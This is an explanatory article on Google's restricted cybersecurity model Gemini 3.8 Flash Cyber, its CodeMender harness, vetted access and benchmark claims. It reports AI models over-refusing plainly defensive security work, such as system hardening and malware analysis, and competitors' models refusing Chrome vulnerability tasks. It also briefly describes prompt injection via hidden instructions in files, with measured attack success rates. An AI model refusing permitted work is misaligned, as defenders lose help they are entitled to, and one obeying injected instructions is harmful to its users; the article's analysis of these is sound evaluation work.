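# Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber: Google's restricted release of a cybersecurity model

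## What Google announced, and the terms needed to follow it

Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber is an artificial intelligence model that Google built to find and fix security flaws in software. Google released it on 2 September 2026 together with Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose model. In *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*, Google executives Doshi and Popa (2026) presented the two as variants with a shared core.

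Developers can buy 3.8 Flash through Google's programming interface, and subscribers to Google's paid AI plans can use it in the Gemini app. The Cyber variant is available only to organisations that Google has vetted, through the Fairwind Program, which Google's vice president for security and privacy introduced the same day (Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*).

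### The Flash line

Google's Flash models are smaller, faster and cheaper to run than its largest models, called Pro. Google also sells a lighter line, Flash-Lite, although *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) calls Flash the smallest in the range. Customers pay by the token, a chunk of text about as long as a short word. Gemini 3.8 Flash launched at $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens. Both prices are introductory and will later double, according to *Gemini 3.8 Flash is out with a new focus on cybersecurity* (Oberoi, 2026).

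The cost of a task depends on the number of tokens used as well as their price, and one model may need far more tokens than another for the same task. Shao compared costs on DeepSWE, a test in which a model turns a short request into a working change to an existing program. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, a larger model from Google's competitor Anthropic, each passed about 74% of the runs. The average task cost $2.36 with Gemini and $11.84 with Claude. However, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that 3.8 Flash cost about 40% more per task than its predecessor, 3.7 Flash, at the same token prices, largely because it wrote more.

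Google released new Flash models quickly that summer. Gemini 3.6 Flash came out on 21 July, the same day as an earlier security model, 3.5 Flash Cyber. Gemini 3.7 Flash followed on 13 August, and 3.8 Flash three weeks later. Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Google's chief executive had promised for June, had still not appeared. The Flash models came out faster partly because they are smaller. Shao notes that changing a small model takes less computing capacity, so several research teams can try different approaches at once.

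New models come out so quickly that any comparison with "the best model" goes out of date within weeks. Google retired 3.7 Flash on 8 October and began routing requests for it to 3.8 Flash, according to its change log for developers. Five days later it made Gemini 4 Argon, a next-generation model, generally available.

### Finding, confirming and fixing a flaw

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to make it do something its owner did not intend. For example, an online shop might let customers log in to view their invoices. The invoice page checks that a visitor has logged in, then displays whichever invoice the visitor's browser requests without checking that it belongs to that visitor. The missing check is a vulnerability because it lets one customer see another's name, address and purchases.

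An exploit is code or input that uses a vulnerability. Here it is just a request for someone else's invoice. A patch is a code change that removes the vulnerability. In this case, a line or two would be enough to check that an invoice belongs to the logged-in user before showing it, and to refuse the request if it doesn't.

Securing the shop takes three separate jobs, which Flynn lists as finding, verifying and fixing.

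Finding means reading the code and noticing that a check seems to be missing. This is easy on one short page but hard in a program of several million lines, partly because the check may be somewhere else. Another part of the shop's software might already filter out other people's invoices before they reach the page, which would make the suspicion a false alarm.

To confirm the vulnerability, an engineer sets up a private copy of the shop with two made-up customers, logs in as one and asks for the other's invoice. If the invoice appears, the vulnerability is real. A security team with hundreds of suspected flaws badly needs this step, because every false alarm wastes someone's time.

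A patch has to remove the vulnerability without breaking the shop, as blocking every invoice would. The engineer has to repeat the earlier test to confirm that the attack no longer works, then confirm that customers can still open their own invoices. The programmer may also have forgotten the same check on the pages for receipts and delivery notes.

### Why the same knowledge serves attackers

Attackers and defenders do the first two jobs in the same way. A thief who wanted the shop's customer list would look for the same missing check and try the same request, but on the real shop. People in the field call such capabilities dual-use, meaning useful for both defence and attack. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* warns that "in the wrong hands" the capabilities that help defenders become an equally powerful threat. Of the three jobs, patching favours defenders the most, since an attacker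 has little reason to repair the shop.

Defenders also have more work to do than attackers. Popa, who leads security for Gemini, said that an attacker needs one significant flaw among millions of lines of code, while a defender has to remove all of them (Plumb, 2026, *Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash is built for agents*). A tool that makes flaws easier to find helps both. Whether it helps defenders more depends on who gets it first and how quickly defenders can patch what they find, which is the argument for giving them a head start.

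Companies that sell general models to the public handle dual-use requests with safeguards, measures that make a model refuse a harmful request or stop it from completing one. But a general model usually has little besides the wording of a request to judge it by. The shop's own engineer and the thief could ask in the same words whether the invoice page reveals other people's data, and the model would either refuse both or help both, depending on how strict its safeguards are.

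Defenders do run into this. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Borges, Price and Levinson, 2026) studied 2,390 real examples from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a contest for student teams. The three researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models. They found that models refused requests containing security-sensitive keywords 2.72 times as often as neutral requests that meant the same thing, so the gap reflects a reaction to vocabulary. Refusals were most common in plainly defensive work. Models refused 43.8% of requests for system hardening, which means closing off weak points in a computer's set-up, and 34.3% of requests for analysing malicious software. Models refused more often when told that the user had permission.

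Those rates come from a March 2026 paper and may not hold for later models. In July, Google wrote that it had trained 3.6 Flash to minimize refusals of beneficial requests (Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber*). But refusals were still a problem that month. *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) described a test in which models looked for vulnerabilities in new changes to Google's Chrome browser. Google could not show results for competitors' models newer than Claude Opus 4.6 because those models' safeguards made them refuse the work. Popa and Flynn had a product to promote, but refusals are easy to observe, and their account fits what Borges and colleagues measured.

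With 3.8 Flash Cyber, Google shifted much of its checking from individual requests to the customers who make them. The model has looser safeguards on security work than 3.8 Flash, which Doshi and Popa give as the reason for restricting access. An organisation proves its identity once, before getting access, and its engineers should then meet fewer refusals. The arrangement depends on how good the vetting is and how well each organisation controls its own staff.

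### The model, the harness and the score

On its own, a model only takes in text or other data and produces text. To open a file, start a test copy of a shop or see the result, it needs a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, runs it repeatedly and checks its output. Google DeepMind's harness for security work is CodeMender.

In the invoice example, the harness would fetch the invoice page's code and pass it to the model, which might flag what seems to be a missing ownership check. The harness would then start the private copy, run the test the model proposed and return the result. The model would then write a patch, which the harness would also test. A person might see only the end of this process. SecurityBrief US describes such a sequence in CodeMender, which passes a patch to a human reviewer only after checks indicate that it fixes the underlying problem, works as intended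 and follows the project's style rules.

CodeMender, the harness, can run with different models. When Google offered it to cloud customers in July, the default model was Gemini 3.5 Flash, with two other general models as alternatives, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*. Flynn confirms that any Google Cloud customer can still run CodeMender with publicly available models. Google therefore restricts only the specialised model, and a company outside the Fairwind Program can use the same harness with a general one.

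The choice of harness can greatly change a test result. In November 2026, Google DeepMind published scores on SWE-sweep, a programming test, for its later model Gemini 4 Neon and two competitors, each run with two harnesses.

| Model | Provider harness | Mini-SWE harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 39.0% | 12.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10.1% | 3.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 8.3% | 11.6% |

Google's model scored three times as high with one harness as with the other. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored higher with the harness that lowered the other two models' scores, and it rose from third place to second. Each percentage therefore measures a model and a harness together, and a comparison between two models means little unless the reader knows which harness each one used.

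Many of the scores for these models carry the label pass@1. This is the share of tasks solved in a single attempt. Results vary from one attempt to the next, so testers often run each task several times and average:

pass@1 = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ / nᵢ)

Here N is the number of tasks, nᵢ is the number of attempts at task i, and cᵢ is the number of those attempts that succeeded. Suppose a model tries each of four tasks five times and succeeds 5, 4, 1 and 0 times. Its pass@1 is the average of 100%, 80%, 20% and 0%, which is 50%. If the testers counted every task the model solved at least once in five tries, the same attempts would give 75%. Pass@1 is stricter and closer to what a user gets from asking once. Google DeepMind's earlier *Gemini 3 Deep Think model evaluation* reports every Gemini score as pass@1 unless marked otherwise, averaged over several trials on the smaller tests.

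A "single attempt" can include several calls to the model. For one of the July model's published scores, Google set CodeMender to call the model up to five times before submitting one final report, and counted the result as pass@1. That is a fair use of the term because CodeMender had to settle on one answer before it was marked, but it differs from calling the model once and uses more computing. Google's case for small models is partly that a harness can make many calls if each one is cheap.

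### Three questions about the release

Finding, confirming and fixing vulnerabilities are different tasks, and some are more useful to an attacker than others. To understand what 3.8 Flash Cyber is for, readers need to know which of these tasks Google trained it to do well and what its safeguards still prevent.

Under Google's terms, governments, operators of critical infrastructure, maintainers of widely used software and other partners may use Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. This group is broader than the one in Constantin's (2026) headline, *Google releases Gemini 3.8 Flash and a cybersecurity variant limited to governments*.

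Google reported that Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber achieved a pass@1 of 47.2% on CWE-Bench, a test of whether coding agents can patch vulnerabilities. This means that slightly less than half of its attempts succeeded. Whether that is a strong result depends on how hard the tasks are, what counts as a correct patch and how other models did under the same conditions.

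## The earlier version: Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, July 2026

Google announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, the predecessor of Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, on 21 July 2026. Google made it by fine-tuning Gemini 3.5 Flash, which means training that general model further on a narrower kind of work. Popa and Flynn name two collections that helped Google choose good training examples. One is OSV.dev, a Google-run database of more than 700,000 vulnerabilities in open-source software. The other is over ten years of results from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source programs by feeding them large numbers of random inputs.

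By July, Google was already running the model on its own code for Chrome, Android, Cloud, Ads and YouTube. In one exercise, a Google Cloud research team used it to find flaws in public APIs and a sensitive internal service within two hours. The model then produced a working exploit. Google promised the model only to governments and "trusted partners", citing dual-use risk.

Google had released a different security model, Sec-Gemini v1, the year before. Burzstein and Tishchenko (2025), in *Google announces Sec-Gemini v1, a new experimental cybersecurity model*, described it as a tool for analysts who investigate attacks. It combined Gemini with Google's current data on hacking groups and known vulnerabilities. In their example, an analyst asks about Salt Typhoon, a hacking group, and the model describes the group and explains the vulnerabilities associated with it. In their two published tests,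 the model answered multiple-choice questions about threats and sorted vulnerability descriptions into CWE types. Neither test required it to search a program for unknown flaws or write a patch. Google offered Sec-Gemini v1 free to selected organisations and professionals for research. Popa and Flynn do not mention it in their account of how Google built 3.5 Flash Cyber.

### Whether the July pilot opened

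In its announcement, Google promised access "soon" through CodeMender, in a limited pilot that would expand over time. A day later, Infosecurity Magazine described the pilot as already running. IT Brief New Zealand described it as upcoming, for "a small set" of governments and partners. Google had published no price, selection criteria or general release date, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026).

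It is unclear whether any outside organisation used the model before September. The only early testers Popa and Flynn name are Wiz, a cloud security company that Google owns, and security engineers at Google Cloud. In July, Google Cloud's documentation for the product, *CodeMender overview*, listed only general models. After 3.7 Flash came out in August, Google Cloud made it the default and listed older general models as alternatives, but did not add 3.5 Flash Cyber. The omission is significant because Google Cloud later added 3.8 Flash Cyber to the same documentation, although access to that model is also restricted. Flynn did not mention the July pilot when he launched the Fairwind Program on 2 September.

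The only source for a pilot already under way in July is one sentence in the press, which conflicts with what Google had written the day before. Google may still have given a few partners private access without announcing it.

### How CodeMender works

Google DeepMind introduced CodeMender as a research project in October 2025, before the model's release. In that phase, it contributed 72 security fixes to open-source software under human supervision. It also rewrote older code to prevent whole classes of vulnerability.

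In July 2026 Google turned the project into a product for cloud customers. SiliconANGLE's *Google expands Gemini with cheaper models and a bug-hunter* (2026) describes three steps for finding and fixing a flaw, which Google calls scan, verify and remediate. To verify a flaw, CodeMender builds an exploit and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that the customer controls. It writes a patch only if the exploit works, and a developer then approves the changes. Customers can also build CodeMender into their automated systems and let it run without supervision.

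The full code stays on the customer's machines. But CodeMender sends selected pieces of code, proposed patches and the results of commands to Google, which can keep session data for up to seven days, according to TechRepublic.

Google built CodeMender to address the delay between finding a flaw and patching it. Finding a flaw now takes minutes to days, while developing, testing and approving a patch can take 20 to 70 days, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud launches AI cybersecurity agent CodeMender*. The same article quotes Viernickel, a product director at Google: "We strongly believe that the agent is better than the model by itself." Early testers of CodeMender included Salesforce, Robinhood and Palo Alto Networks. Robinhood's head of security operations said CodeMender found critical vulnerabilities that Robinhood's other AI tools had missed. This is evidence for the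 harness, and SiliconANGLE does not link any of these companies to the restricted model.

In one of Google's tests, CodeMender called 3.5 Flash Cyber up to five times for each report. Google describes CodeMender's calls to the model as several agents working together, so each call is probably a whole run in which an agent reads files, tries things out and responds to the results. Popa and Flynn do not explain how CodeMender chooses between agents that disagree.

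### The case for a small model

Popa and Flynn argue that a small model suits this work because a program can take so many routes. Each time a program checks a condition, such as whether a visitor has logged in, its route divides. Twenty yes-or-no checks in a row allow 2²⁰ routes, or about a million, and a vulnerability may appear on only a few of them. Many calls to a cheap model can cover more of these routes than a single call to a large model, however well the large model reasons about each one.

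Simple probability shows when this works. If one call finds a certain flaw with probability p, and the calls are independent of each other, then the chance that at least one of k calls finds it is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A small model with a 20% chance of finding the flaw in one call would have a 67% chance of finding it in five calls. That is higher than the chance for a large model that finds the flaw half the time in one call.

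The weakness of this approach is that repeated calls add nothing if the small model follows the same route each time. Popa and Flynn acknowledge that basic security models can get stuck and report the same issue repeatedly, but they write that 3.5 Flash Cyber kept finding new vulnerabilities as the number of calls grew.

The saving also depends on how many calls a task needs. Anthropic's Mythos, the best-known large model for security work, cost $50 per million output tokens, and Gemini 3.5 Flash cost $9, according to The Next Web's *Google shipped three cheap Gemini models and a Mythos rival*. Google did not publish a price for 3.5 Flash Cyber. If it cost the same as 3.5 Flash, five calls would cost $45 in output for every $50 spent on one Mythos call of the same length, a saving of only 10%. A customer who needs one or two calls would save far more, so the argument for the model on price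 is strongest for routine work. Popa and Flynn mention frequent scans and checks on each change to a program, where a company might run the model thousands of times and rarely find anything.

### What CyberGym tests

Google compared 3.5 Flash Cyber with its competitors mainly on CyberGym, a public test from the University of California, Berkeley. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built it from 1,507 vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz had found in 188 open-source projects and that developers had since patched. The projects have a median of about 387,000 lines of code.

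For each task, the agent receives the code as it stood before the patch, a working copy of the program and a short description of the vulnerability. The descriptions have a median length of 24 words and give details such as the type of flaw and its approximate location. The agent must produce an input that triggers the vulnerability. It can test inputs on the program and revise them based on the results.

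The testers run the agent's final input on the versions of the program from before and after the patch, using a tool that makes a program crash when it mishandles its memory. The input has to crash the unpatched version but not the patched one. The second condition shows that the agent triggered the flaw in the description rather than a different one. The score is the percentage of tasks in which the agent meets both conditions.

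CyberGym therefore mostly tests whether an agent can confirm a vulnerability. Doshi and Popa call it the standard industry benchmark for finding vulnerabilities, but the main version gives the agent a description of the vulnerability. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, succeeded on about 9% of the tasks with the description and 3.5% when Wang and colleagues ran a version without it.

The test is also narrow, covering only errors in how programs handle memory, almost all of them in programs written in C and C++. Reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla attribute more than 70% of severe vulnerabilities to these errors. But CyberGym cannot detect flaws that don't cause a crash, such as an online shop showing one customer another's invoice, and it does not test patching. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider test, since built by several of the same researchers,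 that covers discovery, confirmation and patching across 920 vulnerabilities.

Google's model may have been trained on some of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym. CyberGym takes its vulnerabilities from OSS-Fuzz, and Google used OSS-Fuzz results to select training examples. Popa and Flynn do not say whether Google first removed the vulnerabilities in CyberGym. Wang and colleagues found that four earlier models did not do significantly better on vulnerabilities that became public before their training data ended. That is reassuring about models trained on general internet text, but it does not rule out an advantage for a model trained specifically on vulnerabilities.

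### Why a score from five calls is not comparable with one attempt

CyberGym scores rose quickly. The best result on the full test in the original paper was 17.9%, from Claude Sonnet 4. By July 2026 the leading models, including 3.5 Flash Cyber, scored above 80%. 3.5 Flash Cyber scored higher than Anthropic's Mythos Preview and close to Mythos 5 and two OpenAI models, according to Punto Informatico's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber sfida Mythos 5 e GPT-5.5-Cyber*, an Italian report on Google's chart.

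Popa and Flynn label all the results in that chart pass@1, including Google's, which came from up to five calls. They took the competitors' scores from publications by those companies, which had used their own harnesses and settings. Anthropic's scores were for one attempt at each of the 1,507 tasks, according to *Section 3*, a set of notes on the company's safety documentation for Mythos Preview.

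Extra calls are especially useful on CyberGym because an agent can check most of its own work. It has the unpatched program, so it can run an input and see whether the program crashes. If only one of the five calls succeeds, CodeMender can pick out that one. It may still choose wrongly because the agent does not have the patched version, but the combined score should be close to the share of tasks that at least one of the five calls solves.

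The CyberGym paper shows how much combining attempts can add. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 in four harnesses, and it scored about the same in each. When they counted a task as solved if any of the four runs had solved it, the score rose to 18.4%, nearly double the best single result. Five calls in the same harness would probably differ less and so add less. Still, a model that uses five calls and scores a few points above a competitor may well score below it with only one.

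Agentpedia's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reproduces a CyberGym chart that Google published in September, in which 3.5 Flash Cyber has a pass@1 of 77.5%. Google's July chart had placed it above Mythos Preview, which scored 83%, so its score fell by at least about five points between the two charts. Doshi and Popa do not discuss the change. The most likely explanation is that Google used fewer calls the second time, which would put 3.5 Flash Cyber below Mythos Preview on equal terms. The 86.2% that Plumb reports for 3.8 Flash Cyber comes from the September results, so 77.5% is the better figure to compare it with.

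A customer may reasonably care more about the five-call score, because CodeMender would work that way in practice. The useful comparison for that customer is what each system finds for the same money, but Google did not publish one for CyberGym.

### Google's own tests

Google also ran three tests of its own, in which it could give different models the same task. Popa and Flynn write that they tested 3.5 Flash Cyber without its safeguards.

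The clearest numbers come from tests on V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript in web pages. Google gave each model the same number of calls and counted the separate issues it could confirm.

| Model | Confirmed issues in V8 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | 55 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 |

Ten of the 55 issues were ones that neither of the other models found. Counting separate issues is sensible because a model gets no credit for reporting the same flaw twice. The count also supports the argument for small models, since 3.5 Flash found more issues than the larger Claude model even without special training.

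The fine-tuning itself raised the number of issues from 47 to 55, or 17%. This is a modest gain, given that Google considered the fine-tuned model too risky to sell openly but sold 3.5 Flash to any cloud customer. The public model's safeguards may make the practical difference larger. Popa and Flynn do not give the number of calls, the severity of the issues or the results of any repeat runs, so part of the gap could be chance.

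Big Sleep, a Google team that uses AI to search for vulnerabilities, built the second test. It consists of critical, hard-to-find vulnerabilities in very complex programs such as Chrome and Apple's Safari browser. Popa and Flynn write that 3.5 Flash Cyber "significantly surpassed" both 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash in single attempts, and SiliconANGLE reports that it also beat Claude Opus 4.6. Popa and Flynn call the test independent, but its designers also work at Google, on a different team.

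Google's third test used the system that checks each new change to Chrome's code for vulnerabilities. The vulnerabilities had never been public, so no model could have seen them in training, which makes memorized answers less of a risk than in CyberGym. Again, 3.5 Flash Cyber did much better than 3.5 Flash. Google left competitors' models newer than Claude Opus 4.6 out of this test because they refused the tasks.

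Omitting the newer models is fair for comparing what a security team with ordinary access could use, since those models would also have refused to look for vulnerabilities for that team. Including them, with scores near zero, would have made Google's model look even better.

But the test cannot show how 3.5 Flash Cyber compares with the best models of July 2026. Google removed the safeguards from its own model and tested its competitors' models with theirs in place. A fair comparison would have included Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber, the models Anthropic and OpenAI offered for security work, but neither appears in the Chrome results. Claude Opus 4.6 was a weak substitute. It scored 67% on CyberGym, 16 points below Mythos Preview (*Section 3*), so a model could beat it comfortably and still be well behind the leaders.

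As a result, Google's July figures compare 3.5 Flash Cyber with the newest competing models only on CyberGym, where the models were tested under different conditions. The only competitor tested under the same conditions as 3.5 Flash Cyber was an older model.

None of the four tests measured patching, although Google presented the model as one that finds and fixes flaws. TechRepublic pointed out two days after the announcement that Google had also not published how often the model raised false alarms, how often developers accepted its patches, or how often those patches broke something else.

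## Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber: purpose, test results and safeguards

Google published no patching results for its July model, but it gave patching much more prominence in September. Doshi and Popa write that Google invested in fixing vulnerabilities "from the start" and prioritised it over offensive skills such as exploitation. Flynn promises tested patches in minutes to organisations that used to spend weeks fixing a vulnerability by hand. He presents the model as an alternative for defenders to large models, which are expensive to run, and small open ones, which struggle with complicated fixes and come without a harness.

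Defenders already have more reports of flaws than they can easily handle, so a tool that only found more would add to the backlog. Doug Turner, an engineering director for Chrome, said that reports to Google's vulnerability research programme had shot up almost overnight. He blamed generative AI and spoke of a "vulnerability apocalypse", according to Plumb.

Although the emphasis is on patching, 3.8 Flash Cyber also triggered the vulnerability in 86.2% of CyberGym tasks. Wiz tried the model on penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with the owner's permission to find its weak points. Doshi and Popa give no score on a test devoted to exploitation, so readers cannot check how much Google limited that skill. Google DeepMind does list results on two such tests, ExploitGym and WebExploitBench, for Gemini 4, Google's next generation of models.

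### What the two variants share and where they differ

Google trained the shared core partly on cybersecurity, and Doshi and Popa list this as one reason both variants became better at coding and reasoning. The model that anyone can buy has therefore learned some of the same skills as the restricted one. Doshi and Popa do not say whether the Cyber variant also had separate training, as the July model did.

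The difference Google does describe is in the safeguards. According to *Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash takes on bigger AI models* (Markovic, 2026), standard 3.8 Flash restricts help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Cyber variant is more permissive about cybersecurity, so Google restricts access to it.

Google has not listed the requests that Flash Cyber accepts and standard 3.8 Flash refuses. The Fairwind Program's rules let partners use the models for authorised threat simulation, reverse engineering (working out how a finished program works) and malware analysis, provided that the purpose is defence or academic research. Standard 3.8 Flash presumably refuses at least some of this work. Google DeepMind's model card for 3.8 Flash shows that unjustified refusals rose by 1.1 percentage points compared with 3.7 Flash, but that test covers borderline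 requests of all kinds, so it is weak evidence about security work.

A model that reads other people's code needs protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a file for the model to follow. Gray Swan, an AI security company, measured how often such attacks succeeded within a certain number of attempts. *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026), an article for the AI company Vellum, reports success rates of 6.0% against 3.8 Flash Cyber, 5.5% against 3.8 Flash and 9.2% against 3.7 Flash. The rate was slightly lower for Claude Opus 5, at 4.8%, and much higher for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at 27.0%. The looser safeguards on security work seem to have made the Cyber variant only slightly more vulnerable to these attacks.

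### CyberGym and the test in 20 languages

Google published scores for 3.8 Flash Cyber on two tests of finding vulnerabilities. The figures below come from Google's charts, as Zeeb reproduces them.

| Model | CyberGym | Google's test in 20 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | 86.2% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 85.6% | not given |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | not given |
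| Gemini 3.7 Flash | not given | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | 77.5% | 46.6% |

On CyberGym, the gain over the July model is large. At 8.7 points, it amounts to about 131 of the 1,507 tasks. The lead over GPT-5.5-Cyber is only 0.6 points, or about nine tasks, and chance could easily account for it. With one attempt at each task, the standard error of the score is:

√(0.862 × 0.138 / 1,507) ≈ 0.009

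The standard error is 0.9 percentage points, which is larger than the lead. CyberGym is still much more precise than earlier tests. The largest of those had about 200 tasks, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *CyberGym Benchmark*, and the same score on 200 tasks would have a standard error of 2.4 points.

As in July, differences in testing conditions may affect the scores more than chance does. Doshi and Popa do not say whether Google again took its competitors' scores from the competitors' own publications, or how many times the harness called 3.8 Flash Cyber for each task. It is fair to conclude that Google's model had joined the leading group on this test. That group is crowded and includes GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model. By November, Google had left CyberGym out of its comparison tables for Gemini 4 and was using other security tests.

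CyberGym covers almost only C and C++, so Google also built a test in which a model must find many kinds of vulnerability in complex programs written in 20 languages. An online shop's software is more likely to resemble these programs than the ones in CyberGym. Doshi and Popa do not say how many tasks the test has, what counts as a success or how often the model raises false alarms. Google compared the model only with earlier Google models.

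Gemini 3.7 Flash, a general model that any developer could buy, beat the specialised 3.5 Flash Cyber by more than 12 points. Google had considered 3.5 Flash Cyber too risky to sell openly, but within a month general progress had given the public a better tool for this task. The 3.7 Flash score may even be too low, if its safeguards made it refuse some of the tasks.

Neither chart includes standard 3.8 Flash. Its scores would show how much of the improvement came from the shared core and how much from whatever Google did differently for the Cyber variant. That comparison would help customers decide whether to apply for the restricted model.

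### Chrome patches

Doshi and Popa report that, in a comparison by Chrome's security engineers, the model wrote 2.6 times as many correct patches for Chrome vulnerabilities as the best commercial models, which were much larger. They do not name those models, give the number of vulnerabilities or explain how the engineers decided that a patch was correct.

The lead is surprisingly large. If every model worked on the same vulnerabilities, the best competitor fixed at most 38% of them (1 ÷ 2.6), even if Google's model fixed them all. On CWE-Bench, an outside test of patching, 3.8 Flash Cyber scored slightly below the leading competitor, so something about Chrome, or about how the team ran the comparison, probably favoured Google's model.

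Training may be part of the explanation. In July, Popa and Flynn wrote that Google's security models learn to read large projects such as Chromium, the open-source code that Chrome is built on. A competitor's model would have had less training on that code and on what the Chrome team considers a good patch.

Refusals may also matter, because a model that refuses a task produces no patch. In Google's July tests on Chrome, competitors' newer models refused the work. Suppose the team had 100 vulnerabilities. A competitor's model refuses 60 and correctly patches 20 of the remaining 40, while Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber attempts all 100 and correctly patches 52. Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber would produce 2.6 times as many correct patches, although each model fixed about half of what it attempted.

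Constantin describes the result as an improvement in patch accuracy, but Doshi and Popa give a count of correct patches. Accuracy is the share of a model's patches that are correct, and the two models barely differ in accuracy in the example above. The Chrome team may reasonably prefer the count, since a model that refuses is no use to them. But the count is weak evidence that Google's model is better at writing patches.

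### Wiz's test, and why recall needs a false-alarm rate

Wiz compared 3.8 Flash Cyber with other leading models, which Doshi and Popa do not name, on its own penetration testing benchmark. Wiz found that 3.8 Flash Cyber had 7.5% to 9.7% higher recall at a cost 2.3 to 5.2 times lower. Google lists Wiz among its Fairwind partners, but Google also owns Wiz, which it bought earlier in 2026 for $32 billion, as Plumb reports.

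Recall is the share of the real flaws that a model finds:

recall = real flaws reported ÷ all real flaws present

Testers can calculate it only for a system whose flaws they already know. Recall takes no account of false alarms, so a model could reach 100% by reporting every line of a program as a flaw. A second measure, precision, covers this:

precision = real flaws reported ÷ everything reported

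Suppose the online shop from earlier has 50 flaws, and two models examine its code.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported | 40 | 400 |
| Real flaws among them | 30 | 35 |
| False alarms | 10 | 365 |
| Recall | 60% | 70% |
| Precision | 75% | 9% |

Model B has higher recall, but if an engineer needs an hour to check each report, the company pays for 360 extra hours of work to find five more flaws. Most companies would choose model A. Doshi and Popa give Wiz's recall figure without a precision or false-alarm rate, so the result is incomplete.

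A harness such as CodeMender can make a model's false alarms less important, because its verification step should remove many of them using computing time instead of an engineer's time. Doshi and Popa do not say whether Wiz used CodeMender, or whether the cost figures include any checking.

The figure "7.5-9.7% higher" is also ambiguous. Zeeb reads it as percentage points. If a competitor's model had a recall of 60%, a lead of 7.5 points would put Google's model at 67.5%. If Wiz meant 7.5% of the competitor's score, Google's model would be at 64.5%.

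The saving depends on the price of 3.8 Flash Cyber, which Google has not published, as Zeeb notes. Wiz may have used the introductory token prices of standard 3.8 Flash, which will double in January 2027. If so, the competitors' models at their current prices would then cost only 1.15 to 2.6 times as much for the same work. At the lower end of that range, a customer would save about 13% by using 3.8 Flash Cyber.

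### The critical flaw found in under two hours

Google's Cloud Vulnerability Research team used the model to find what Doshi and Popa call a "critical foundational vulnerability". The work took less than two hours, and they write that such research usually takes months. Plumb reports that, according to Turner, the model also found a vulnerability that had been in Chrome's code for 13 years.

Both stories are good evidence that the model can find serious flaws that people have missed. Chrome's code is public and many researchers study it, so a flaw that remained there for 13 years must be hard to notice.

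Doshi and Popa do not say how many other searches the team ran, how many of those found nothing or how much guidance the researchers gave, so it is unclear how often the model succeeds. The "months" are an estimate of how long such work normally takes, and nobody timed a person looking for the same flaw. The speed is not evidence of progress since July, because the same team had already found serious flaws within two hours using 3.5 Flash Cyber.

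### Whether Google's security claims are all internal

Constantin objected in The Next Web that "the security claims are all internal", citing the Chrome patches and the two-hour find as examples. The table below covers these and Google's other published results for the model.

| Result | Who designed the test | Who produced the result |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym score | University of California, Berkeley | Google, as far as the announcement shows |
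| CWE-Bench score | Collinear AI | Collinear AI, by Google's account |
| Resistance to prompt injection | Gray Swan | Gray Swan |
| Test in 20 languages | Google | Google |
| Chrome patches | Google | Google |
| Recall in penetration testing | Wiz, which Google owns | Wiz |
| Flaw found in under two hours | no test | Google |

Constantin is right about both of his examples but wrong to say "all", because three of the seven results come from tests that outsiders designed. CyberGym is a mixed case because anyone can examine its tasks and rules, but Google reported its own score, and the tasks come from flaws that Google's OSS-Fuzz service found.

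His objection applies to the results that make Google's model look furthest ahead. On CyberGym, the model led its closest competitor by less than the margin of error, and on CWE-Bench it was slightly behind. The large advantages, in Chrome patches and the cost of penetration testing, come from Google and a company it owns. They may still be real, since Google has a huge amount of code to protect and a strong interest in knowing which model protects it best. But outsiders can confirm only that the model was about as good as its leading competitors. That is a strong result for a small model if Google's low prices also apply to the Cyber variant.

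### The model card for 3.8 Flash

A model card is a short document in which a developer describes a model, its tests and its known limits. Google DeepMind published a card for 3.8 Flash in September. The card does not mention the Cyber variant and lists distribution channels only for the standard model. Google does not appear to have published a separate card or safety report for 3.8 Flash Cyber.

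For the most serious risks, the card relies on Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), its policy on dangerous capabilities, which was revised in April 2026. The policy sets critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could raise the risk of severe harm. A model reaches the single level for cybersecurity if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

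Google sets an alert threshold below each critical level to warn it before a later version crosses that level between two full assessments. When a model reaches the threshold, Google examines how close it is to the critical level and plans a response, which may include stronger safeguards. If Google decides that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may change the alert threshold instead. For two other kinds of risk, Google also tracks a lower level of capability at which harm could be significant but not severe. It has not set such a level for cybersecurity.

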